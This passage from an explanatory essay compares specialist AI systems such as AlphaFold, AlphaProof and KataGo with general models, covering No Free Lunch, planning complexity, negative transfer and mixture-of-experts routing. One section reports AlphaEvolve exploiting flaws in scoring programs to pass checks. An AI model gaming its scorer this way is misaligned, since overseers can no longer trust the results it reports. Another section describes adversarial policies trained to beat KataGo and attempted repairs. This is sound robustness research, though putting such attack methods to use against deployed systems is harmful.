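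Its successors have concentrated on drug design. Boltz-2, which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the company Recursion released in June 2025, also estimates how strongly a molecule binds to a protein. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs, a sister company of Google DeepMind, reported that its drug design engine had more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on a hard test with unfamiliar combinations of proteins and molecules. The company has kept the engine's design secret, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the gain came from knowledge of chemistry rather than from data or computing power.

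AlphaProof, another DeepMind system, applies AlphaZero's loop to mathematics. A position is whatever remains to be proved, and a move is a line of proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The program succeeds when Lean accepts the whole proof. A line can contain any formula, so the number of possible moves is unlimited. A language model trained on mathematics and code suggests a few for the search to explore. Mathematics also has no opponent to practise against, so the developers used a language model to turn about a million written problems into some 80 million Lean statements, and AlphaProof learned by trying to prove or disprove them. For very hard problems, it also generates variants of the problem and trains on those.

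At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems and a companion geometry program solved a fourth, for a combined silver-medal score. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took up to three days, while contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours. A year later, Harmonic's system Aristotle solved five of the six 2025 problems with proofs that Lean checked. It combines a search for formal proofs with a language model that drafts arguments in ordinary mathematical prose. General language models have since gone much further in mathematics.

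AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in May 2025, improves programs using general language models from Google's Gemini family, without training a new network. A user supplies a starting program and a second program that scores candidates. The language models read earlier candidates and their scores, then propose changes to the code. The system runs and scores the new versions and includes a selection of good and varied ones in later prompts. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method based on Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm. It also found a rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources.

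Yuksekgonul and colleagues take this approach further in *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) by continuing to train a general language model on the one problem they want to solve, temporarily making it a specialist. They care only about the best solution it finds, so it doesn't matter if the training makes the model worse at everything else.

These systems differ a lot in which parts are task-specific. In AlphaFold 2, those parts include the structure of the network. In AlphaZero and AlphaProof, they are mostly the rules and the practice material, and in AlphaEvolve they are little more than the starting code and the scoring program. AlphaEvolve is hard to classify as general or narrow, because a general model proposes the code but the superhuman result is a narrow program.

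### Changed rules, unfamiliar data and bad scores

A change of rules can make a trained network much less useful, even if the procedure that trained it still works. In 2020, DeepMind researchers and the former world chess champion Vladimir Kramnik used AlphaZero to explore nine variants of chess, including one without castling, and trained a new network from scratch for each. The old network would still have played legally, because AlphaZero's search generates moves from whatever rules it receives, but its move suggestions and position evaluations would have been learned under the old rules.

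A Go program's strength can depend even on the size of the board. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, uses a version of AlphaZero's method. Its *Finetuned 9x9 Neural Net*, which the project tuned for several months on small-board games, is much stronger on that board than the main networks. In its May 2026 release notes, the project still directs players to separate networks for 9 × 9 boards and for boards larger than 19 × 19. This seems to favour specialists, but the 9 × 9 network also had extra training, and the comparison doesn't show how much of its advantage came from that and how much from its narrower focus.

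AlphaFold 2 becomes much less accurate when it can find fewer than about 30 related protein sequences. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) tested later models by replacing the amino acids in known binding pockets, so that the molecule that usually binds there should no longer have fitted or stuck. AlphaFold 3 and similar models often still placed the molecule in the pocket. They seem to have learned which proteins usually hold which molecules better than they learned the physics of binding. Narrowness may not be the cause, because a general model trained on the same binding data could easily learn the same shortcut. To avoid it, the general model would need knowledge of physics from another source and the ability to apply it here.

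Other failures come from the objective. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems in 2025 and found that it was very good at exploiting mistakes in their scoring programs. In one problem they wanted a polygon with every corner equally far from four other corners, and their scorer counted distances as equal if they agreed to high precision. AlphaEvolve put many of the corners in almost the same place, so the distances passed the check.

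The proposals in that case came from general language models trained on plenty of mathematics, so a lack of broad knowledge can hardly be the explanation. Any strong enough optimiser, narrow or general, will tend to find such gaps if it receives credit only for the score. An advantage of narrow tasks is that people can sometimes write the objective exactly. Checkmate leaves no loopholes, and a Lean proof leaves very few. But Lean checks only the statement it receives, so it can accept a correct proof of a mistranslated problem, which is no use to the person who asked.

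In science, the training objective is often a stand-in for something harder to measure. AlphaFold is trained to predict shapes like those in the database, most of which are static snapshots of molecules that move. Biologists may want to know how a protein changes shape as it works, and drug designers want to know how strongly a molecule binds. AlphaFold can predict structures very well without answering either question. Boltz-2 tries to answer the second by also estimating binding strength.

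### How weak players beat superhuman Go programs

KataGo is much stronger than any person in an ordinary game of Go. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it by two games to one, but he had a two-stone head start and KataGo had only 20 seconds for each move. According to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report, he won the deciding game by avoiding fights and holding secure territory. People in the Go world had thought that even one win would be a good result for him.

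KataGo loses badly to some much weaker players. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat it. The training loop was much like AlphaZero's, except that the attacker learned from games against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of against itself. During its search, the attacker used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it could not see the network's weights.

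The first attack exploited how the game ends. Go players take turns placing stones to surround territory, and the game ends when both pass. The attacker left a few doomed stones inside KataGo's territory, and KataGo, playing without any search, passed as if it had already won. Under the scoring rules that computer programs use, those stones cancelled the territory around them, so KataGo lost 99.9% of the games. KataGo had trained under these rules, so the losses were more than a technicality, even though human players would have agreed that the stones were dead and given KataGo the win. A hand-written ban on early passing stopped the attack, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 games.

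Wang and colleagues repeated the training against the patched program and produced a more serious attack. The new attacker gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it by filling all the empty points next to it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning usually stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture. The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move, which is enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best people. At 10 million simulations, which would take over an hour per move on good home hardware, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games.

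The attacker loses to human amateurs. Its training used about 14% as much computation as KataGo's, and it mostly learned one trick. People can learn the trick too. A Go expert on the team studied the attacker's games and then, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of the games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. The expert even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

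### Attempts at repair

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small fraction of its practice games from positions where the ring attack was under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the repaired program, and the attacker started winning again with a slightly different ring.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this repair and two others. In the first of these others, attacker and defender took turns learning to beat each other over nine rounds. The second changed the type of network. KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer combines information from neighbouring points on the board. Its developer had suggested that KataGo judges whether a group is safe by a local method that fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues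 therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. In each case below, the attacker trained further against the repaired program.

| Repair | Attacker's win rate | Simulations per move by the defender |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo's practice on ring positions, May 2023 version | 47% | 4,096 |
| The same, December 2023 version | 65% | 4,096 |
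| The same, May 2024 version | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine-round arms race | 42% | 65,536 |
| Vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

The rows do not fairly rank the repairs, because the attackers had different amounts of training. The repairs did make attacks harder. A separate attacker trained against the winner of the arms race won 81% of games when the defender ran 512 simulations per move, but only 4% at 4,096. Still, the defenders kept losing to rings that differed from the old ones in ways a person would hardly notice. KataGo's December 2023 version also lost 91% of games at 512 simulations to an unrelated trick that led it to give away two stones for no reason.

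*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025) describes a more recent attempt, a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. This network reduced the attack's estimated chance of success from 70.44% to 23.91%. However, the test used 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, and no new attacker was trained against the network. Tseng and colleagues had already found that defending against a fixed attack is easy, so the result suggests that the network handles rings better but is little evidence that it would withstand an attacker trained to beat it.

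*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a forum post about the original attack, describes two possibilities. KataGo might almost have the right concept of a living group, with one or two errors that more training could fix. Or it might have so many errors that new attacks would always turn up. The results of later experiments fall between the two. Most of the reliable attacks belong to the ring family, which is a hopeful sign, but repairs against some ring attacks don't work well against others. Tseng and colleagues think that practice against a large enough collection of attacks might solve the problem. In their arms race, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to defend against them, so a way to find attacks with less computing would help.

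### Whether narrowness is to blame

The vision transformer also lost, so convolution is unlikely to be the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that plays only against an equally strong opponent with the same habits may never reach the positions that would expose its mistakes. In theory, idealised forms of self-play lead to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but KataGo's training evidently fell well short of that. Methods that train against a varied population of opponents may do better. If self-play is the cause, the problem is a lack of variety in training, which is a kind of narrowness that a general model could also have.

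Tseng and colleagues also consider the broader explanation that deep learning itself may be prone to such failures. Image classifiers and large language models fail badly too on inputs designed to fool them. These failures should be easier to prevent in Go than in most domains, because an attacker can only make legal moves and the programs are much stronger than people. This evidence suggests that building only narrow systems for the sake of safety would not reliably protect those systems from a clever opponent.

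Narrowness probably makes the failures harder to repair. Tseng and colleagues note that people can easily tell a novice how to defend against the ring attack. KataGo can't accept verbal instructions and doesn't learn during a match, so its developers have to train it on thousands of examples. A system that could process both language and Go might be able to use a one-sentence warning, but none of these experiments tested such a system.

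## Arguments that specialists will outperform general systems

AlphaZero and AlphaFold outperformed every other system at their tasks when they appeared, but that doesn't show that specialists will always win. Goldfeder and colleagues think they will, based on a theorem about learning, the difficulty of planning, the drawbacks of making one model do many jobs, and examples from nature and markets. These arguments are largely independent, so a flaw in one doesn't refute the others.

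### The No Free Lunch theorem

Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved the best-known version of the theorem in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. It concerns search algorithms, which look for a good input to an unknown function by checking one input at a time. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give the exact statement. For any two algorithms a and b that never check the same input twice, any number of checks m, any performance measure c and any score k,

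Σ δ(k, c(Y(f, m, a))) = Σ δ(k, c(Y(f, m, b))), summed over every function f

Y(f, m, a) is the list of values that algorithm a has found after m checks of f, and c turns that list into a score. δ is 1 if the two things in its brackets are equal and 0 otherwise, so each side of the equation counts the functions on which an algorithm scores k. The two algorithms therefore get each possible score on the same number of functions, so their average scores must be equal.

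*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives a version of the no free lunch theorem for supervised learning, where an algorithm receives the correct labels for some inputs and predicts the rest. Averaged over all functions from inputs to labels, every algorithm has the same error rate on its predictions. With two possible labels, that rate is one half, the same as tossing a coin.

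Functions that assign 0 or 1 to each of three inputs are enough to show both versions, because there are only eight of them. In the table, two searches look for a 1, starting from the left or from the right, and are scored by the number of checks they need. Two learners are given the values at inputs 1 and 2 and predict the value at input 3. "Repeat" predicts the same value as at input 2, and "switch" predicts the opposite.

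| Values at inputs 1, 2, 3 | Checks from the left | Checks from the right | "Repeat" | "Switch" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | never finds a 1 | never finds a 1 | right | wrong |
| 0, 0, 1 | 3 | 1 | wrong | right |
| 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 2 | wrong | right |
| 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | right | wrong |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 3 | right | wrong |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | wrong | right |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 2 | wrong | right |
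| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | right | wrong |

Each search finds a 1 on the first check for four functions, on the second for two and on the third for one, and it fails on the function that has no 1. Each learner predicts the value at input 3 correctly for four of the eight functions. A cleverer learner would do no better, because any pair of values at inputs 1 and 2 fits two functions, one with a 0 at input 3 and the other with a 1.

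Goldfeder and colleagues correctly conclude that no algorithm is best for every problem and that better performance requires assumptions about the tasks. But the no free lunch theorem gives every function equal weight, and Lattimore and Hutter point out that this is strange. If every possible history of the sky's colour were equally likely, a thousand years of blue skies would be no evidence that tomorrow's sky will be blue.

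Suppose we care only about functions whose values never fall from left to right: 000, 001, 011 and 111. "Repeat" is now right three times out of four and "switch" only once. The search from the right finds a 1 on its first check whenever there is one. Igel and Toussaint explain when no algorithm can have this kind of advantage. If the functions in a set are equally likely, all algorithms perform equally well on it only when shuffling the inputs of any function in the set always gives a function in the set. Of the 255 non-empty sets of the eight functions, only 15 meet this condition, and for slightly larger problems the share is almost zero.

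Wolpert (2020) replies to this objection in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* He denies that the theorems recommend giving all possible problems equal weight, and adds that unequal weights do not by themselves justify any particular algorithm. Someone still has to show that the algorithm suits the problems people actually meet. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) try to do this for neural networks in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. They rearranged tables of data, such as records of airline delays, into images and trained vision networks on them. Although the tables had no spatial structure, the networks learned enough for the researchers to prove useful limits on their errors with new data. The researchers explain this by arguing that most real data follow fairly simple patterns, which neural networks favour. Wolpert would rightly call this an assumption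 about the world, but it seems to hold in a great many fields.

The theorem also doesn't compare a specialist with a generalist on a task that both can do. In the example, suppose people also care about the functions whose values never rise (000, 100, 110 and 111). "Repeat" is right on three of these four as well. No rule can do better in either family, because each contains two functions that differ only at the last input. So one rule matches the best possible specialist in both families. Its errors on 010 and 101, which zigzag, offset this success, but they don't matter if nobody needs to predict zigzags.

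Goldfeder and colleagues also repeat that no finite system can be good at everything. However, the no-free-lunch theorem does not address limited resources, because Wolpert and Macready count the candidate solutions an algorithm checks and ignore its running time. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) notes that many standard learning algorithms are generic procedures that take a model of the field as an input. The same procedure can therefore be used for different jobs, with specialised assumptions supplied for each.

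### Planning in the worst case and in practice

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that much of what people mean by "do anything" amounts to planning, which is intractable in general. *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) analyses a simple form of planning, in which a problem consists of a list of conditions that are true or false, a set of actions, a starting state and a goal. Each action has preconditions and effects. For example, moving block C from block A to the table requires that C is on A and that nothing is on C. Its effects are that C is on the table and A is clear. A hundred conditions allow more than 10^30 states, and the shortest plan can be exponentially long.

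Bylander proved that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete, even if no action has more than two preconditions and two effects. This means that it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. Nobody knows a method that solves all such problems quickly, and most computer scientists believe there is none.

Uncertainty makes planning even harder. *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* (Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 1998) gives the example of building a sand castle. Digging a moat works half the time, and building the castle works with probability 1/2 if there is a moat and 1/4 if there isn't. Digging once and then building therefore succeeds with probability 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/4, or 3/8. This is easy to calculate, but the number of possible histories can double with every uncertain step, so even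 calculating a long plan's chance of success can be intractable.

Restricting the problems can make planning easy. Bylander found a fast method for a class of problems that includes a slightly modified version of the blocks puzzle. In that puzzle, the method is to put every block on the table and then build the towers from the bottom up. Goldfeder and colleagues infer that a specialised agent can use the structure of such restricted problems to avoid the worst cases.

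But a worst-case result implies only that some problems will defeat any fast method, and those problems could be rare. *Phase Transitions in Classical Planning* (Rintanen, 2004) examines randomly generated planning problems. When there are few actions, there is almost certainly no plan, and a simple test usually detects this. When there are many, a plan almost certainly exists, and a program can find it without search by taking the most promising step each time. The hard problems lie in between, and in Rintanen's experiments difficulty peaked at about two to two and a half actions per condition. Cohen and Beck found that planners occasionally take enormously longer than usual on problems that are easy on average, although adding some randomness to the search helps. These results don't prove that everyday planning is easy, because everyday problems are not random, but they do show that planning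 can be intractable in general and easy most of the time.

The difficulty also comes from the problem rather than the breadth of the system solving it. Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse, is PSPACE-complete, so even a program that plays only Sokoban faces the worst case. And a general system can use the structure of an easy problem if it recognises that structure.

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, compared language models with specialised planners on 360 new problems from eight domains. In a version updated in 2026, Google's language model Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of them, while the best specialised planner, which had 30 minutes for each, solved 234. The language model solved more of the problems about making sandwiches for children with allergies (44 to 23) but fewer of those about directing planetary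 rovers (16 to 31). When the researchers replaced every meaningful name with a random string, the model's total fell to 231. On the blocks puzzle, it often put every block on the table first, which is the shortcut in Bylander's easy case, although it was not built specifically for that puzzle.

The specialised planners kept two advantages. They ran on a single processor core and often finished in seconds, while the language models needed large clusters of chips. They also remained well ahead at finding the shortest plan rather than any plan that works. The evidence from planning favours specialists more for their low use of computing power and their guarantees of finding the shortest plan than for the range of problems they can solve.

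### When tasks compete inside one model

A more direct argument for specialists is negative transfer, in which training one model on several tasks can make it worse at some of them. The usual explanation is that the tasks' gradients conflict. A task's gradient lists how much its loss, or error score, would change if each of the model's weights increased slightly, and training moves the weights in the opposite direction. The common test for conflict between two tasks, given in *CRLoMTL* (2026), is to multiply their gradients weight by weight and add up the results. If the total is negative, the tasks are pulling the shared weights in conflicting directions.

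Two tasks can conflict in a model whose output is its single weight, w. Task A needs an output of 1 and has the loss (w − 1)². Task B needs −1 and has the loss (w + 1)². At w = 0.5 the gradients are −1 for task A and 3 for task B, so reducing one loss increases the other. The gradients sum to 2, so a gradient descent step with a learning rate of 0.1 moves w to 0.3. Task B's loss falls from 2.25 to 1.69, but task A's rises from 0.25 to 0.49. Training ends at w = 0, where both losses are 1, although two separate models could each reach a loss of zero.

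A second weight removes the conflict. If the output is w + v for task A and w − v for task B, the model can treat the tasks differently. With both weights starting at zero, the gradients are (−2, −2) and (2, −2), and the test gives −4 + 4 = 0. Training now leaves w at zero and raises v to 1, where both losses are zero. The tasks are as different as before, so the original conflict came from having too few weights.

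*CRLoMTL* lists other possible causes of negative transfer, including differences between tasks in difficulty and in the amount of data. *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction* (2025) measured a case in which the amount of data seems to matter most. A small model learned to predict both the hardness and the electrical resistivity of alloys. With 1,000 examples of resistivity, it explained 83% of the variation in hardness. With 5,000 it explained 87%, but with 25,000, about 31 times the number of hardness examples, it explained only 76%. The two tasks' gradients were almost exactly at right angles throughout, with an average cosine of −0.0002 on a scale from −1 (opposed) to 1 (aligned). The paper takes this as a possible sign of slight conflict, but the figure varied by 0.028 either way, too much for so small an average to be evidence of it. The larger task probably dominated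 the training.

In *TRINITY* (2026), a system for finding the highlights of videos, the gradients of three training objectives conflicted at first, but the conflict soon faded to nearly nothing. *Resolving Token-Space Gradient Conflicts* (2025) reports that researchers still disagree about whether conflicting gradients cause much of the harm. It also found that a common remedy, giving each task its own copy of the weights whose gradients conflict, can make transformers fit their training examples too closely and do worse on new ones.

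The largest measurements concern languages. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) reports 774 training experiments on models with up to 8 billion weights. For pairs of languages, it measured how much text a model trained equally on both needed to match a model trained on only one of them in that language. A score of zero means that the two-language model needed twice as much text in total, so the second language neither helped nor hurt. Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese helped one another, as did Swedish and Norwegian, while Urdu and Pashto did badly with every partner. Interference was more typical than help, with an average score of −0.23 for pairs that share a script and −0.39 for pairs that do not.

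This is evidence for specialisation, and it comes from the kind of model that the single-path view relies on. However, Longpre and colleagues found that the penalty for adding languages shrinks as models get larger, as we would expect from the example with two weights. DeepSeek-R1, an openly available language model, has 671 billion weights, far more than any model in their experiments. If the trend continues at that size, negative transfer would matter most for small models, which developers use when they need speed or low cost.

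### Organisms, firms and copies

Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to evolution. An animal that can live in many environments carries traits suited to each, but never the ideal combination for any one of them, so natural selection tends to favour designs that fit local conditions. They see the same process in markets, where competition removes firms that do not perform well enough. They expect AI models that cost too much or make too many errors in the areas that matter to lose out to models that suit those areas better.

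It is reasonable to predict that selection will favour specialists, but it favours whatever suits the conditions, and sometimes that is a generalist. Rats and crows thrive in cities because they can eat almost anything. Most people have replaced their camera, map and music player with a phone, although a good camera still takes better pictures. The analogy supports specialists only where being slightly better at one thing matters more than convenience. This is often true in drug design but rarely true of holiday photographs.

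The analogy with organisms also fails because a general model, unlike a bear, can be copied. A developer can fine-tune the copy, which means training it a little further on one task, and still have the original if the copy gets worse at everything else. The trade-off that drives specialisation in nature, where one body has to serve every purpose, therefore applies to each copy but not to the developer.

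Longpre and colleagues compared training a model for one language from scratch with fine-tuning a multilingual one, and found that the better choice depends on the computing budget. Where fine-tuning is better, the stronger specialist is built from a more general model.

The analogy with animals is strongest for running costs. An animal has to feed a large brain even when it isn't using it, and a company has to pay for a large model's chips and electricity. A small specialised model that does one job a million times a day can save a lot of money, even if the large model does the job equally well.

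### What the "experts" in a mixture of experts do

Many large language models already use only part of their network at a time, and Goldfeder and colleagues regard this as an admission that specialisation works better. In an ordinary language model, every token (a word or piece of a word) passes through all the weights in each layer. In a mixture-of-experts model, some of those weights are divided into blocks called experts, and a small network called a router selects which experts process each token. Mixtral 8x7B, which *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) examines, has eight experts in each of 32 layers, or 256 in all.

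Mixtral uses two experts per layer for each token. Suppose the router gives expert 3 a probability of 0.4, expert 7 a probability of 0.1, and every other expert less than that. The layer runs only those two, rescales their probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2, and adds their outputs in those proportions. The next layer has its own router and eight experts, so the token may take a different route there. Training adjusts the routers and experts together, without anyone assigning experts to subjects such as biology or French.

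The experts do specialise, but mostly not in what people would call tasks. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) suggests that they have very narrow roles, which vary with depth. Experts in early layers join pieces of words together, those in middle layers handle syntax, deeper ones retrieve subject knowledge, and the last ones enforce formatting rules. The paper also describes two camps of researchers with broader accounts. One thinks experts cover whole subjects such as coding or biology, and the other thinks they mainly handle the surface of language, such as grammar. The first camp is partly right, since some of the deeper experts resemble subject specialists.

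Accounts of the same model can disagree. The survey *Mixture-of-Experts in Remote Sensing* (2026) reports that Mixtral's experts divide up language families and separate code from ordinary text, while *The Expert Strikes Back* lists the Mixtral research among studies finding that experts specialise by grammar. Specialisation also varies by model. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) measured how strongly routers favoured each expert for Hebrew or for English. In a model from Alibaba's Qwen family, the router favoured 56.2% of experts for one of the languages, compared with about a quarter in Nvidia's Nemotron.

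A simpler reason to use this design is that it lets developers add weights without adding much computation per token. It doesn't save memory in the same way, because the model may need any expert for the next token. Corrêa and colleagues note that DeepSeek-R1, a mixture of experts, needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of memory on its chips. A true specialist could do without most of that memory.

An expert also cannot work by itself, because it depends on the layers before it, the attention mechanism that all tokens share, and training alongside the other experts. Routing is therefore good evidence that a division of labour helps inside a model, but weak evidence that separate systems would do better. Goldfeder and colleagues blur this distinction when they predict that a general system will not match a specialist "unless it internally recovers specialization". With that exception, almost any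 success by a general model could count as a success for specialisation, which makes the prediction nearly impossible to refute.

### Proteins and laundry

Goldfeder and colleagues sum up their case by saying that the AI that folds proteins should not also fold laundry. They think it highly unlikely that a system that did both would outperform a specialist at either task. The example suits their argument because the tasks have little in common. Laundry requires cameras and hands, which protein folding does not. Training on one task would probably help little with the other, whereas learning Spanish makes Portuguese easier to learn.

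Even if training on laundry does little to help a model with proteins, it need not do much harm. It takes time away from proteins when the training budget is fixed, but that time may not be worth much. AlphaFold 2 learned from a limited collection of known structures, and once a model has learned what it can from such a collection, more training on the same data may add little. A developer could then spend extra computing power and weights on laundry without taking anything useful away from proteins. A fair test would give the combined model everything the protein specialist had, add the laundry training, and compare the two on new proteins. Goldfeder and colleagues report no such test. Even if they are right that the combined model would not exceed the specialist, it might still match it.

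If one model can match the specialists at both skills, the tasks themselves don't require separate systems, though cost and convenience might still lead to them. A household robot has to react in a fraction of a second, perhaps on its own hardware, and doesn't need weights that encode protein chemistry. A biologist can wait a few minutes for an answer and has no need for a model that can control a pair of hands. A company might well sell two systems for these uses, each a smaller copy of the same parent model with the unneeded parts removed. The products would be specialised, but the single-path view would still have been right about how to build them, since both would have come from one line of research.

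## Evidence that one general model can overtake specialists

A developer can sell trimmed copies of one parent model only if the parent is good at everything the copies have to do. People who expect such a parent usually reason as follows:

1. Computing power keeps growing, and methods that can use more of it eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge of a field.
2. What a model learns from one task often helps it with others, so training one model on everything is more efficient than training many models separately.
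3. A large enough general model will therefore match or beat the specialists in each field.

The history of AI strongly supports the claim about computing power. Transfer between tasks occurs, but unevenly, as Longpre and colleagues found for languages, so the conclusion depends heavily on direct comparisons between general models and specialists.

### The bitter lesson

Sutton (2019) argues in *The Bitter Lesson* that AI researchers keep building their own understanding of a subject into their programs. This is satisfying and helps in the short term, but progress then levels off, and a method that relies on large amounts of search or learning overtakes those programs. Chess researchers were dismayed when deep search beat Kasparov in 1997, because many had spent years on programs that used human understanding of the game. Go followed the same course 20 years later. In speech recognition,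 statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract as early as the 1970s.

Sutton argues that researchers plan as if computing power were fixed. If it were, adding knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve a program. But far more computing power becomes available over a period slightly longer than a typical project.

Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year hardware gives about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, spending on hardware grows about 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result about threefold. The product is roughly 11, which they round down to a tenfold yearly increase in "effective compute". At that rate, built-in knowledge that helps as much as ten times the computing power gives a lead of only one year. However, Sutton's argument relies on falling hardware costs, which alone would take nearly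 six years to produce a tenfold gain. The rest of the yearly increase comes from rising budgets, which cannot grow this fast forever, and from better algorithms, which depend on human ingenuity.

In a related objection, *A Better Lesson* (2019), Rodney Brooks argues that human knowledge has moved into the design of networks and data sets rather than disappeared. Image-recognition networks, for example, work well partly because people designed them to treat an object the same way wherever it appears in the picture. Sutton acknowledges that vision networks still build in convolution and certain invariances, so the two disagree mostly about how much this matters. Broad assumptions like these seem to last longer than detailed ones about edges or chess openings.

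Goldfeder and colleagues accept the bitter lesson but deny that it counts against specialists, since a system can be devoted to proteins without having knowledge of them built in. Sutton's examples support them. Deep Blue played only chess, and the winning speech recognisers only recognised speech. In each case, a more general method produced a better specialist. Sutton's essay therefore gives good reason to expect general methods to win, but it contains no case of one model beating the specialists in several fields.

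Sutton himself does not consider large language models an obvious application of his lesson. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he objected that they learn to imitate what people write instead of learning from the consequences of their own actions.

### Reward is enough

In *Reward Is Enough* (2021), Sutton, David Silver (who led the work on AlphaZero) and two colleagues propose that maximising reward in a rich environment is enough to produce all the abilities associated with intelligence. In one example, a squirrel is rewarded only for avoiding hunger. To maximise that reward, it has to recognise good nuts, move well enough to reach them, remember where it buried them and mislead other squirrels that might steal them. Perception, movement, memory and social ability would all develop because they serve one goal, so none would need its own theory or objective.

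If this is right, it removes one reason for expecting the three branches to stay separate, because chess, walking and conversation would not need different principles of learning. But Silver and his co-authors do not guarantee that an agent would learn quickly, and evolution needed an enormous number of animals to produce a squirrel. An agent's abilities also depend on its environment. AlphaZero maximised its reward extremely well but learned only to play board games. Agents that pursue reward in different environments could share a learning method and still become different specialists, as AlphaZero's chess and shogi networks did.

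### Finance and medicine

BloombergGPT, a model with 50 billion weights that Bloomberg announced in March 2023, was an early test of whether a language model needs to specialise. About half of its training text was financial documents, many from the company's own archives, and the rest was general material. It did better on financial tasks than open models of similar size.

Later that year, Li, Chan and colleagues compared BloombergGPT's published scores with those of general models in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* One test asks a series of linked questions, many requiring arithmetic, about a company's report. BloombergGPT had answered about 43% correctly, while GPT-4 answered about 76% correctly without seeing any worked examples. BloombergGPT was slightly better at finding the names of people, companies and places in financial agreements,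 scoring about 61 to GPT-4's 57. A much simpler statistical model, trained on labelled examples of that task, scored about 83.

In medicine, Google's Med-PaLM 2, a language model tuned on medical questions, scored 86.5% in May 2023 on a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. In November, Nori, Lee and colleagues at Microsoft (*Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*) raised GPT-4's score to 90.2% without changing its weights. For each new question, they gave GPT-4 similar practice questions with reasoning it had written itself. They then had it answer several times with the options in a different order and took the most common answer. This was still a form of specialisation, since it used thousands of medical practice questions. A year later, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview scored about 96% without any of these steps.

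Size is a serious confounder in these comparisons. OpenAI has never published the size of GPT-4, but the model almost certainly used far more computing power than BloombergGPT. Because the winning general model was also larger, nobody can tell whether breadth helped it or whether an equally large financial model would have done better still.

Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024) largely removed this problem in *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*. They compared medical language models with the same-sized general models they were built from, choosing the best prompt for each model separately. When each model was given three worked examples, the medical version did better in 12.1% of comparisons and worse in 38.2%. The rest were statistical ties. The general models had probably already been trained on a lot of medical text, so training them on more of it added little.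 A hospital's private records might be more useful, because no general model has been trained on them.

### Mathematics, from the olympiad to open problems

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the specialist systems AlphaProof and its companion geometry program were clearly ahead of general models. A year later, OpenAI reached the gold-medal threshold of 35 points out of 42 with what it called a general-purpose reasoning model. According to The Decoder, the model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, with no internet access or other tools, and wrote its proofs in ordinary prose. Three former medallists graded the proofs. OpenAI said that it had not trained the model specifically for the olympiad.

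| Year | System | Type | Problems solved | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | Specialists | 4 of 6 | Problems in formal language, up to three days |
| 2025 | OpenAI's experimental model | General | 5 of 6 | Prose, contest time |
| 2025 | Google's Gemini Deep Think | General, with extra mathematical material | 5 of 6 | Prose, contest time |
| 2025 | Harmonic's Aristotle | Specialist built partly on a language model | 5 of 6 | Proofs that Lean checked |

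The general models matched the specialists in 2025 but did not overtake them, since none of these systems solved the sixth problem. Their main advantage was convenience, because they could read the problems as the contestants did and nobody had to build a search program around a formal language.

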